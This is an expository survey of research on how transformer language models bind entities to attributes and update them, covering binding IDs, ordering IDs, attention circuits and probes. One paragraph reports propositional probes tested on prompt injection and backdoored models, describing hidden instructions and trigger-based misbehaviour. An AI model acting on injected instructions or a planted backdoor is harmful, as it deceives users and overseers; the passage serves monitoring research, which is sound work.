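A share of 90 per cent requires a margin of $d = \ln(9m)$, which is about 2.9 for Ann's two outdated cities and about 5.2 for twenty. With a smaller margin, the head retrieves a mixture of old and new cities.

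The programs are also prone to different errors. If the table program applies "she moves to Bath" to a woman other than Ann, it overwrites that woman's correct city and a later correction can't restore it, whereas a log still contains the earlier entry. But a log makes it easy to return an outdated value, especially when a question gives the city and asks for the person. For example, the latest event that mentions York is about Ann, but "Ann" is the wrong answer to "Who lives in York?" because she has since moved to Bath.

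Conditional events cause trouble for both programs. Suppose event 3 is "If Bob leaves Hull, Ann will move to York." The table program has no cell to change yet, so it must store the condition somewhere else. When Bob leaves, it must change Ann's row, although the sentence about Bob doesn't mention her. The log program can store the condition as it stands, but its "the latest wins" rule no longer works. Suppose Ann moves to Bath and then Bob leaves Hull. If the condition still holds, Ann ends up in York, but the latest sentence about her gives Bath.

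Events can also refer back to other events. If event 3 is "Ann moves to the city where Bob lives", the table program immediately writes Hull in her row. The log program has to work out where Bob lived at that point. If it uses his final city instead, it wrongly puts Ann in Leeds. But if event 5 is "Ann moves back to where she lived before York", only the log still contains the answer. Following a chain of such references takes several steps, which a transformer must complete within a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token.

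Some tasks require both kinds of storage. Marcus points out that a chess program must store the history of the game as well as the current board, because a position that occurs three times can lead to a draw.

### Built in or learned

"Transformers have no such place" can mean that their designers didn't build one, or that a trained model doesn't contain one. The standard architecture has no slots for individuals, although researchers have built other models that have them. But the conclusion that transformers cannot update consistently depends on what the trained model contains.

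Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a system with structured representations. In an early reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out that connectionists had already tried many times to build such representations into networks. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises and disputes the resulting dilemma. A network without structured representations can't explain much of thought, while a network with them only shows how a brain might carry out the processes that the older theories already describe. The second kind of network would disappoint a psychologist who wanted a new theory of the mind, but it would be good enough for someone who wants a model to update Ann's address.

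Marcus argued that a network that receives only visible features could never learn to track individuals. If someone replaces your cup of coffee with an identical one while you look away, such a network gets the same input as if the cup had stayed put, so no amount of training can teach it to distinguish the two cases. He compared this to trying to learn colour vision without colour receptors.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to text in general. "The waiter swapped the cup for another just like it" is different input from "The waiter left the cup where it was." If the text doesn't mention the swap, a human reader can't detect it either. The text often gives a transformer the information it needs, but training won't necessarily lead the model to use it. In 2001, Marcus limited his claims to multilayer perceptrons and wrote that whether any other network manipulates symbols is an empirical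 question.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that "it's not enough just to stipulate systematicity" and that one must also describe a mechanism that enforces it, which is a harder demand to meet. They worried about networks with arbitrary gaps, such as one that can draw a conclusion from three premises joined by "and" but not from two or four. A learned slot could have similar gaps, working for two people but not for ten, or for names but not for descriptions such as "Bob's sister". Training somewhat favors general rules, since one rule can predict the next word in many different texts, but it tests them only on texts like those in the training data. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion than step 4, that the architecture permits consistent updating but doesn't guarantee it.

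Marcus supports his claims about current models mostly with errors in their output. He cites tests by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher in which OpenAI's o3 soon made illegal chess moves. We would expect such errors from a model with no record of the board, but also from one that keeps a record and sometimes updates it wrongly. The errors also come from models of 2025 and earlier. The only solid result Marcus knew of from inside a model was a representation of the board in a network trained on the game Othello. Tang and colleagues later added to this evidence by finding that CodeLlama-13B uses information about removed objects, though that information is far less than a full record of each box.

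### Evidence for each criterion

A model could meet some of the five criteria and fail others, so each needs its own evidence:

| Criterion | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Two individuals with the same attributes stay two | Interventions on the activations that pair entities with attributes, in texts about several similar people |
| The representation survives a change of attributes | Edits to many stored facts about a known person, followed by questions about who the name refers to |
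| Every name and role leads to it | Neurons that respond to one person under different names, and questions that identify a person only by role |
| A new value replaces the old one | Questions about a box after several operations, with a count of the answers that give an outdated value |
| Changing one individual leaves the others alone | Questions about Bob after Ann moves, and about other people after an edit to the weights |

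The table and the log give the same answers, so we can't tell from correct answers which one a model works like. An experimenter could block attention from the question to everything before the sentence about Bath. Suppose an earlier sentence gave Ann's job. A model that had gathered her facts into one record while reading the sentence about Bath could still name the job, but a model that looks through the earlier sentences only when a question arrives could not.

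## How entities and attributes are paired in context

"Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" contains the same words as "Pete loves pie and Ann loves jam". A model that stores only which words occurred has no record of who loves what. Psychologists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a brain or computer network records which pieces of information belong together. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a version of this problem with an example about John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

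The problem also arises with vectors. Many researchers assume that a network represents several concepts at once by adding one vector for each. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that addition ignores order, so the two sentences about Pete and Ann would get the same total. Giving each combination of person and food its own vector would require far too many vectors, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn's example would require too many of the more specific features.

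### Tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to design networks that avoid this confusion. His method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In our example, the roles are "what Pete loves" and "what Ann loves", and the fillers are jam and pie. Each role and each filler has its own vector. The method pairs a filler with its role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called a tensor product.

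Suppose jam is (2, 1), pie is (0, 3), Pete's role is (1, 1) and Ann's role is (1, −1). Then

$$\text{jam}\otimes\text{Pete}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{pie}\otimes\text{Ann}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

and the whole sentence is the sum of the two grids:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

If Pete loved pie and Ann loved jam, the top row would be (2, −2) and the bottom row (4, 2), so the two sentences now have different representations.

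To find out what Pete loves, we multiply each row of $M$ by his role vector, number by number, add up the products in each row, and divide by 2, the squared length of his vector. The rows give (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is the vector for jam. Doing the same with Ann's vector gives (0, 3), which is pie. This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. A more general method is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, a third person's role vector would have to be such a sum, so the retrieved foods would start to mix.

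A tensor product can also be overwritten. If Ann changes her mind and now loves jam, we add (jam − pie) ⊗ Ann to the grid, which becomes

$$M'=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both people's vectors now retrieve (2, 1). Ann's old preference has gone, and Pete's is the same as before.

The main drawback is the grid's size. If roles and fillers each have a thousand dimensions, the grid has a million numbers, and *Compositional Distributional Cognition* (2016) notes that the space must keep growing as structures are nested inside each other. *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020) tests ways to compress the grid back into a single vector. One loses some information, and another works better but needs vectors with a special block structure.

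McCoy and colleagues found that a formula based on tensor products closely approximates the representations in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, even though standard language models don't have tensor products built in. They fitted the formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and found that the network's behaviour changed little. They could also edit the pairings. When they moved "clever" from the doctor's role to the lawyer's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. These results show that the network represents the pairings systematically and that they affect its behaviour, but not how the network computes them, since the formula replaces that computation.

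### Binding IDs

A transformer has a simpler option because it keeps a separate vector for every token. It can add one tag to the vectors at "Pete" and "jam" and another to the vectors at "Ann" and "pie". This works only while the vectors stay separate, because their sum would be the same whichever food had which tag.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models use tags of this kind, which they called binding IDs. A typical text in their experiments puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. The model must then name the city where one of them lives. Their hypothesis is that the activations at entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair number $k$ have the form

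$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms represent Alice or France, and the $b$ terms are the tags. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country whose tag matches hers.

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions, mostly on LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023. One, which they call factorizability, is that if the activations at "France" hold only the country and its tag, then replacing them with the activations at the first country in another text should change Alice's country and nothing else. After the swap, the model gave the capital of the new country for Alice and still answered "Bangkok" for Bob, as predicted. When they replaced the activations at the name as well, the model could answer questions about the new person, but it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the options when asked about Alice. They held the activations at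 the other names and countries fixed, so the change couldn't have spread through those.

The other prediction was position independence, meaning that the model matches tags regardless of where the words appear. LLaMA models add position information inside the attention calculation, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob made almost no difference. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, no matter who the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

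They then changed the tags themselves. Over 500 samples, they took the average activation at the second country and subtracted the average at the first. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second should exchange the tags, so that Alice goes with Thailand. The table gives the percentage of questions to which the model still gave the answer that the text supports:

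| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the original answers because the tags match again. The random vectors show that the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

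The model could also reason from the new pairings. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B was told only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question listed which colour the person living in each city likes and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. The model was right 73 to 79 per cent of the time. Swapping one set of tags reduced this to 24 to 28 per cent, and swapping both restored it to 71 to 77 per cent.

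Tags from one kind of text also worked in another. In texts about three people, where guessing would be right a third of the time, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones measured on other texts. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags from the same task, 80 per cent with tags from sentences about people and the foods they like, and 71 per cent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. Mixtures of two tags also worked, unless they were too similar for the model to distinguish. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, with stronger effects in larger models.

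Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. In a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13B had to match labels such as "A" and "C" with the options "Positive" and "Negative". When they copied in only the activations at the end of each option from a text with the labels reversed, the model changed which label it chose. The options came in the same order in both texts, so the choice would not have changed if the model had relied on tags alone. The activations at the end of "Negative" must have held the label as well as the option. They call this direct binding.

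### Ordering IDs

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) proposed that a tag mainly encodes order. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven boxes with one object in each. In one list, Box Z held the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map, and the text ended with "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activation at the box's letter in the last sentence and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the boxes lay in order from first to last along one direction, whatever their letters. Dai and colleagues call a box's place along this direction its ordering ID.

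Moving the activation along this direction changed the answer. For Box Z, the first box in the list, one step produced "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps produced "map". Larger moves generally produced later objects, but in this text three steps produced "map" again, and the object in the fourth box never appeared. Across many texts, three steps most often produced the object from the fourth box. The same method gave similar results in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

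A direction like this might only encode how far into the text a word is. To test this, Dai and colleagues put phrases such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box later in the text without changing the order. The values along the direction followed the order closely and had almost no correlation with the length of the added phrase.

Another of their tests indicates that this direction mainly records the order in which objects and boxes are mentioned, rather than which object is in which box. They wrote texts that mention the same objects and boxes in the same order but don't put any object in any box. The values for the first object and the first box still corresponded, as did those for the second object and the second box. A model can use the direction to pair a box with its contents because the two usually have the same place in their lists.

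This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's position test, because changing a vector's apparent position doesn't erase the order the model has already recorded in it. But in their texts the first person was always paired with the first country, so their results couldn't distinguish a tag for the pair from a tag for its place in the order.

Later studies have confirmed that models use order, but found that order alone doesn't explain how they pair entities with attributes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified order as one of three mechanisms for retrieving an attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a code that includes an index for the relation.

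Models that read images also use order. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that most of the order information comes from the vision encoder, the part that converts an image into vectors for the language model. They trained probes to identify from the vectors at three objects which object came first, second or third. The probes also gave consistent answers on the background, dividing it into strips that lined up with the objects, so in these models the information that helps to pick out an object isn't confined to that object's vectors. Strengthening this signal across the whole image corrected up to 55 per cent of the models' earlier errors on a set of photographs.

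### Reading facts from the activations

If activations contain both the entities and their pairings, a researcher should be able to read whole facts from them. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) presents a method for doing this. The method should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist". Probes at individual tokens identify the names and occupations, and a separate step uses the binding information to join them, so the method doesn't need a new probe for every combination of name and occupation.

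The probes were trained on simple template sentences, but they also worked when the texts were rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. These tests used a fixed list of possible relations and properties, so they don't show that the method would work on unrestricted text.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt also studied three situations in which models give answers that don't match the text. In prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the input is meant to change the model's behaviour. With a backdoor, training has taught the model to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. With gender bias, a model might answer as if Laura were the nurse. In all three, the probes still recovered facts that matched the text. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* compared the method with prompting the model directly about gender, and found that the method helped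 most when the text went against a stereotype.

A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to pair the right attribute with the right person, because the pairing may be in the activations while something else determines the output. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent the text correctly but respond in a way that doesn't reflect it.

### How binding develops in training

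Engineers don't program transformers to add tags, so something in training must favour them. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) observes this process in a small 12-layer transformer trained on short computer programs. The programs had 16 lines, each assigning a variable either a digit or another variable's value, followed by a query for one variable's value. For example, given `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, the model had to work out that `w` is 2. Some answers required four such steps, and other lines contained irrelevant chains of assignments.

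At first, the model learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then rose to 56 per cent as it learned a shortcut, which was usually to give the number from the first or second line. This often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Much later in training, its accuracy eventually rose above 99.9 per cent on new programs, wherever the answer was.

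Interchange interventions showed that, in the final version of the model, the vector at the end of a line such as `b = 8` held the number in one set of directions and the variable's name in another. Replacing only the number changed the answer as expected in 92 per cent of tests, and replacing only the name did so in 87 per cent. The interventions also showed that attention heads passed the number along the chain from one line to the next. This model thus found values by the variable's name, whereas the models that Dai and colleagues studied relied largely on order.

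The model also kept its old shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, an early layer often copied the number to the end of the program. The model used the longer method when the shortcut would fail. It can therefore answer two similar-looking questions correctly by different methods, so an experiment that finds one method doesn't show that the model always uses it.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines whether such mechanisms come from the network's design or the training data. In one task, the model reads a sequence of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must answer "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens with new pairings each time, so the model couldn't learn the pairings in advance.

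To test for binding IDs, they computed the average activation at the final name when it belonged to the first pair and when it belonged to the second. They then replaced one average with the other and measured how often the model switched to the other person's attribute, which they call the flip rate. A high flip rate means the model relies on a tag that works for any name. They estimated the averages on half the names and tested them on the rest.

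The flip rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100 per cent with larger vocabularies. It was also 100 per cent when any token could serve as a name or an attribute in training, but fell to 44 per cent when each token always had the same role. Ordinary text resembles the fixed-role case in that "Ann" is almost never the name of a food, but its vocabulary is much larger and its sentences are far more varied.

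Li and Webb also trained a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, and its flip rate was also 100 per cent. Attention is not necessary for this kind of binding, at least when every input has the same five positions. It is unclear how the perceptron does it. The result weakens any argument against such networks that rests on their design alone. However, the task is much easier than keeping track of Zavy the bear, because the input names each individual.

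Li and Webb varied the data more widely in another task, where the models continued simple patterns of tokens. Almost none of the interventions produced the expected flip with 200 different training examples, but all of them did with 100,000. Some models with small vocabularies reached high accuracy without an abstract code and developed one only after much more training. High accuracy in a small model is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to bind.

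### Is a tag a slot?

A tag has some of the properties of a slot. If tags depend on order and not on content, two cats with identical features will have different tags when the text introduces them one after the other. Experimenters can also replace Alice's country without affecting Bob's, although the model can't change its own earlier activations, because causal masking keeps them fixed.

But a tag only links the vector at Ann's name to the vector at her city, much as a line joins two dots on Strawson's map. It holds no information about Ann herself. The model also assigns tags anew in each text, so the tag that marks Alice in one text may mark a box in the next. Tags measured on sentences about food also work in sentences about countries. A tag is therefore more like the number on one of Heim's cards, which identifies an individual only within a single text, than like Marcus's code for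 cat 32, which would have to stay with that cat permanently.

Even within a text, it isn't clear whether the tag belongs to the individual or to the sentence about them. Most of these experiments stated only one fact about each person or box, so either kind of tag would produce the same results. Suppose a text reads, "Ann lives in Leeds. Bob lives in Hull. Ann plays the cello." If "cello" gets the same tag as "Leeds", the tag belongs to Ann. If it gets a third tag, the model must connect the two facts about her in some other way.

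In some of the texts Dai and colleagues used, several objects were in the same box, so the fourth object might be in the second box. The ordering IDs of a box and its contents still tended to be closer than those of a box and an object from another box. This suggests that the IDs depend partly on which objects belong together, not only on a count of the objects. But all the facts in these lists were of the same kind, and none of them changed. If Ann later moves to York, "Leeds" keeps its existing tag, so giving "York" the same tag would leave two cities that match her.

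## How the paired attribute is found when a question is asked

A tag that links a box to its contents is useful only if the model can follow it to answer a question. In the box task, a question such as "Box 1 contains the" ends at "the", so attention heads must move the answer to that token from earlier in the text.

### One question through the attention heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues traced this path in Llama-7B in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). Each text listed seven boxes labeled with random letters, and the contents never changed. If the labels were numbers, a text might begin "The apple is in Box 1, the computer is in Box 2" and end "Box 1 contains the". The question reverses the word order, which blocks the copying shortcut.

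To find the heads that matter, Prakash and colleagues replaced what one head passes to another with its value from an unrelated text, and measured how far the probability of the right object fell. They found four groups, which work in sequence:

1. Five Structure Readers work at the "1" in the opening description and attend mainly to the words around it.
2. Twenty Position Detectors work at the "1" in the question. They collect what the Structure Readers wrote at the earlier "1", and from this they work out where in the list the answer is.
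3. Seven Position Transmitters copy that position to the last token.
4. Forty Value Fetchers, also at the last token, use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it into the output.

A few heads belong to more than one group because they do different jobs at different tokens. The model reads the object from the object's own token, so the token for Box 1 doesn't have to hold a list of the box's contents.

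The middle groups pass on the object's position, not the box's label or the object's name. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of texts. In the first text, the book is in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C, and the question is about Box C. In the second, the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. When they moved the output of Position Detectors or Position Transmitters from the first text into the second, the answer tended to become "cross", the third object in the second text. The label "Box C" could not have identified the cross, since the second text has no Box C.

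When every head outside the 72-head circuit was fixed at its average output, the model still answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14 per cent, and random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. Without the Value Fetchers, the circuit scored zero but the full model still scored 19 per cent, so heads outside the circuit can do some of the same work. The evidence that the Structure Readers carry out the first step is thin. They are named for what they attend to, and removing them from the full model lowered its accuracy only from 66 to 58 per cent.

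### What fine-tuning changed

Prakash and colleagues then examined three models made by training Llama-7B further. Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations, was no better at the box task than Llama-7B. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic, which is unrelated to the task, but got 82 per cent right.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | Llama-7B's 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
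| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The original heads performed the same functions in all three models. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat-7B, they found that fine-tuning had added heads to the existing mechanism without replacing it. The new circuit had 175 heads in the same four groups, including 54 of the original 72.

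Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from one model to another while both read the same text. Giving Llama-7B the output of Goat-7B's Value Fetchers raised its accuracy to Goat-7B's level, and copying the Position Transmitters' output also helped substantially. They conclude that the tuned models handle positions better and fetch a better representation of the object. However, the Value Fetchers come last, so their output also reflects any improvement in the earlier steps.

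### Three ways to find an answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues went beyond seven boxes to lists of up to twenty pairs or triples, and found that position alone could not explain the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms by what the last token holds just before the model retrieves the answer. With the positional mechanism, it holds the pair's place in the list. With the lexical mechanism, it holds the word from the question, such as "Tim", and the model retrieves whatever goes with that word. With the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer's own token.

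In ordinary text all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the earlier pair of texts about Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim. They took the last token's vector from the second text, where Ann comes second and loves pie, and moved it into the first, which asks what Tim loves:

| What the vector holds | What it finds in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second place in the list (positional) | Joe loves jam | jam |
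| The name Ann (lexical) | Ann loves ale | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tim loves tea | tea |

To test whether the vector held a pointer to "pie" or the answer "pie" itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text to give an answer that the first doesn't contain, such as "cod". If the vector held the answer itself, moving it into the first text should make the model say "cod". This didn't happen when they moved the vector at the last layer before retrieval, but it did one layer later. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer, which couldn't retrieve "cod" because the first text didn't contain it.

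### Why a pointer is needed

The lexical mechanism suits the question "What does Tim love?" The token "tea" can take in information from "Tim", so a search for something marked "Tim" will find "tea".

"Who loves tea?" is harder to answer. "Tim" comes before "tea", and tokens can't attend to later tokens, so nothing at "Tim" records what he loves and the model can't find him by searching for a name marked "tea". In the reflexive mechanism, the first "tea" copies an address for "Tim" from the "Tim" token. The second "tea", in the question, retrieves that address from the first and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

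Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by blocking attention. For questions that need the pointer, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier copy and the token after it, in five of the model's layers, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. For questions that the lexical mechanism can answer, they stopped the word from attending to any of the listed entities, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90 per cent. The lexical mechanism needs only the word itself, which is already in the question.

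### Lists of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about boxes and one about musicians. They tested two of the models on the full set of ten tasks, which also covered subjects such as transport, sport and laboratory experiments.

In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of twenty, the positional mechanism determined almost all answers when the moved vector pointed to the first or last place, but only about 20 per cent when it pointed to the middle. The other mechanisms accounted for more of the answers in the middle, and many of the remaining answers came from places close to the one the vector pointed to, as if the vector encoded "about tenth" instead of "tenth". In groups of three, such as a musician, a style and an instrument, the model relied mainly on the pointer when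 the answer came first in its group and on the word in the question when the answer came last.

The 20 per cent comes from texts in which the experimenters had made the mechanisms disagree, so it is not an accuracy score. When they made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both pointed to.

To test whether the problem came from the number of entities or the length of the text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the lists of twenty. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded short lists, so the number of entities matters more than length at this scale. With 10,000 tokens of filler, though, the model had almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, apart from the first item, and the lexical mechanism was also weaker.

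Tang and colleagues found signs of similar blurring between boxes when a text removes an object. The blurring largely disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples, so how a prompt presents a task may affect which mechanism a model uses.

To check whether the three mechanisms together explain the model's behaviour, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

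$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights $w$ and the width come from fitting the formula to the model's own outputs.

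On new combinations of the three places in the music task, the formula's probabilities were on average 95 per cent similar to those of Gemma 2 2B, where 100 means identical and 0 means no overlap. A version that used only an exact position scored 44 per cent, less than the 50 per cent from treating every answer as equally likely. A version that kept all three mechanisms but replaced the bell curve with an exact position scored about 85 per cent. The full formula did nearly as well on a task about sport and with Qwen2.5 7B.

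### A place in the list is not a person

"The second one mentioned" could mean the second person or the second fact. Most of these experiments can't distinguish the two because each person has one fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separates them with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", where Carol is the third person but the subject of the second fact. In three models, the vector at the end of a question about someone like Carol was closer to the average for second facts than to the average for third facts in 96 to 99 per cent of cases.

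Zhou also tested whether the models use this order. He measured the average change in the last token's vector when a question switched from one place in the list to another, such as from the first fact to the second. He then added that change to the vector for questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer from the intended place in 84 per cent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 36 per cent. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. In lists of up to eight facts, the representations of later places were closer together, and the first place was the easiest to steer the model to, which agrees with half of the U-shaped curve.

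The name still matters early on. Within a single list, the last token's vector first reflected the person in the question, then the fact's position, and finally the answer. A similar shift from name to position occurred during training. After 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B's vectors behaved as if the questions were organised by name, but by 42 billion tokens this had changed to order of mention.

If the model counts facts, the count can't serve as a record of an individual. In the earlier example, a sentence about Bob comes between Ann's city and her cello, so the two facts about Ann would be first and third. The model would need her name, or some other link, to connect them.

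A model that uses order internally may still be bad at answering questions about order. *The Position Curse* (2026) asked models directly for items by their position in a list and found that they struggle with the last few items.

### Newer designs rely less on position

All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. Many newer models vary it between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the experiment on 22 models with lists of twenty. The positional mechanism accounted for the largest share of answers in the thirteen models that use RoPE uniformly across layers. In the nine newer designs, which include Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the lexical or reflexive mechanism accounted for the largest share. Of the answers that fit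 one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B and 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared two small models that another team had trained with the same settings. One used RoPE in every layer. The other used it only in layers where attention covers the nearest 128 tokens, and had no position information in layers where attention covers the whole text. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was half as large in the second model as in the first. A probe for an item's place in the list was right 83 per cent of the time in the second model, compared with 95 per cent in the first, while a probe for the object paired with each box was right 99 per cent of the time in both.

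The second model was much better at finding every value that goes with a key, scoring 81 per cent against the uniform-RoPE model's 35, but it was worse at choosing between similar keys. In one test, a long text contained four numbers, each with a key made of four words, and the model had to give the number for one key. When all four keys shared two words, the uniform-RoPE model got 85 per cent right and the second model got 57 per cent. In the versions trained for longer texts, most of both models' wrong answers were numbers that belonged to another key in the text.

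### Two people called Ann

Names can be ambiguous in the same way. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out that "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle. Suppose a text reads, "Ann the baker lives in Leeds. Bob lives in Hull. Ann the nurse lives in York." If a model retrieves the city using only the name "Ann", Leeds and York match equally well, and it may answer that the nurse lives in Leeds. Retrieving the third city by its position avoids this confusion. But the question "Where does Ann the nurse live?" doesn't give a position, so the model has to match "nurse" to the right sentence before it can use position to find the city.

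Position is a weaker guide in a long list. If Ann the nurse is eleventh of twenty people, between Joe in Bath and Tim in Derby, a vector that holds only "about eleventh" could lead to Bath or Derby. Her name would rule those out, and the rough position would rule out another Ann, a baker, if she came first in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the lexical mechanism had a stronger effect when it pointed close to the place that the positional mechanism pointed to, which would help here. If the two Anns were tenth and eleventh, neither their name nor a rough position would separate them, and the model would have to use their jobs.

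This example is a prediction from the mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues never used the same name twice in a list, and the closest test so far is Enouen and Galhotra's use of similar keys.

Models can also fail when two entities share an attribute. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested sentences that mention two people before a single object, like "Ann bakes and Bob eats the pie", so the object's token has to hold a link to each person. Models often failed on these sentences but did much better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets each person's token hold one link.

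### Wrong answers with the right pairing inside

When a model is asked where someone lives and gives another person's city, it may have lost the right pairing or failed to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari tested this in *Legible Failures* (2026) with lists of eight pairs, each matching a noun with an action word. After each list came 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. They trained probes on the last token's vector in 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Two of the models made too few errors to analyse, including Qwen2.5-14B, which was right 98 per cent of the time.

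In the other fourteen, the probe found the right action word in about 32 per cent of the cases that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight. The probe was detecting more than which words were in the list. When the list stayed the same and the question named each noun in turn, the probe gave the right word about half the time on average across the 16 models, whereas a probe that ignored the question would have scored 12.5 per cent.

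Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the vector towards the probe's answer whenever the probe and the model disagreed. In a similar task with six pairs, this raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 17 percentage points, although it also made some correct answers wrong. The method corrected few errors when they repeated the experiment with a fixed setting on four other small models. In some cases, then, the model had the right pairing at the last token and still gave the wrong answer. In most of the errors, the probe didn't find the pairing, which may have been missing or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

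## One entity with different values in fact, belief and fiction

Suppose Ann lives in York, Carl believes she lives in Leeds, and in a novel about her she lives in Rome. Each city is the right answer to a different question, so a reader needs more than one value for where Ann lives. If she moves to Bath, Carl still believes she lives in Leeds until he hears the news, and she still lives in Rome in the novel. If someone then tells Carl she has moved to Hull, only his belief changes.

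The log of events from the earlier example can handle this if each event also records the contexts in which it counts. Let $C_i$ be the set of contexts for event $i$. The answer for person $x$ and attribute $a$ in context $c$ is then

$$\text{read}_n(x,a,c) = v_k, \qquad k = \max\{\, i \le n : x_i = x,\ a_i = a \text{ and } c \in C_i \,\}$$

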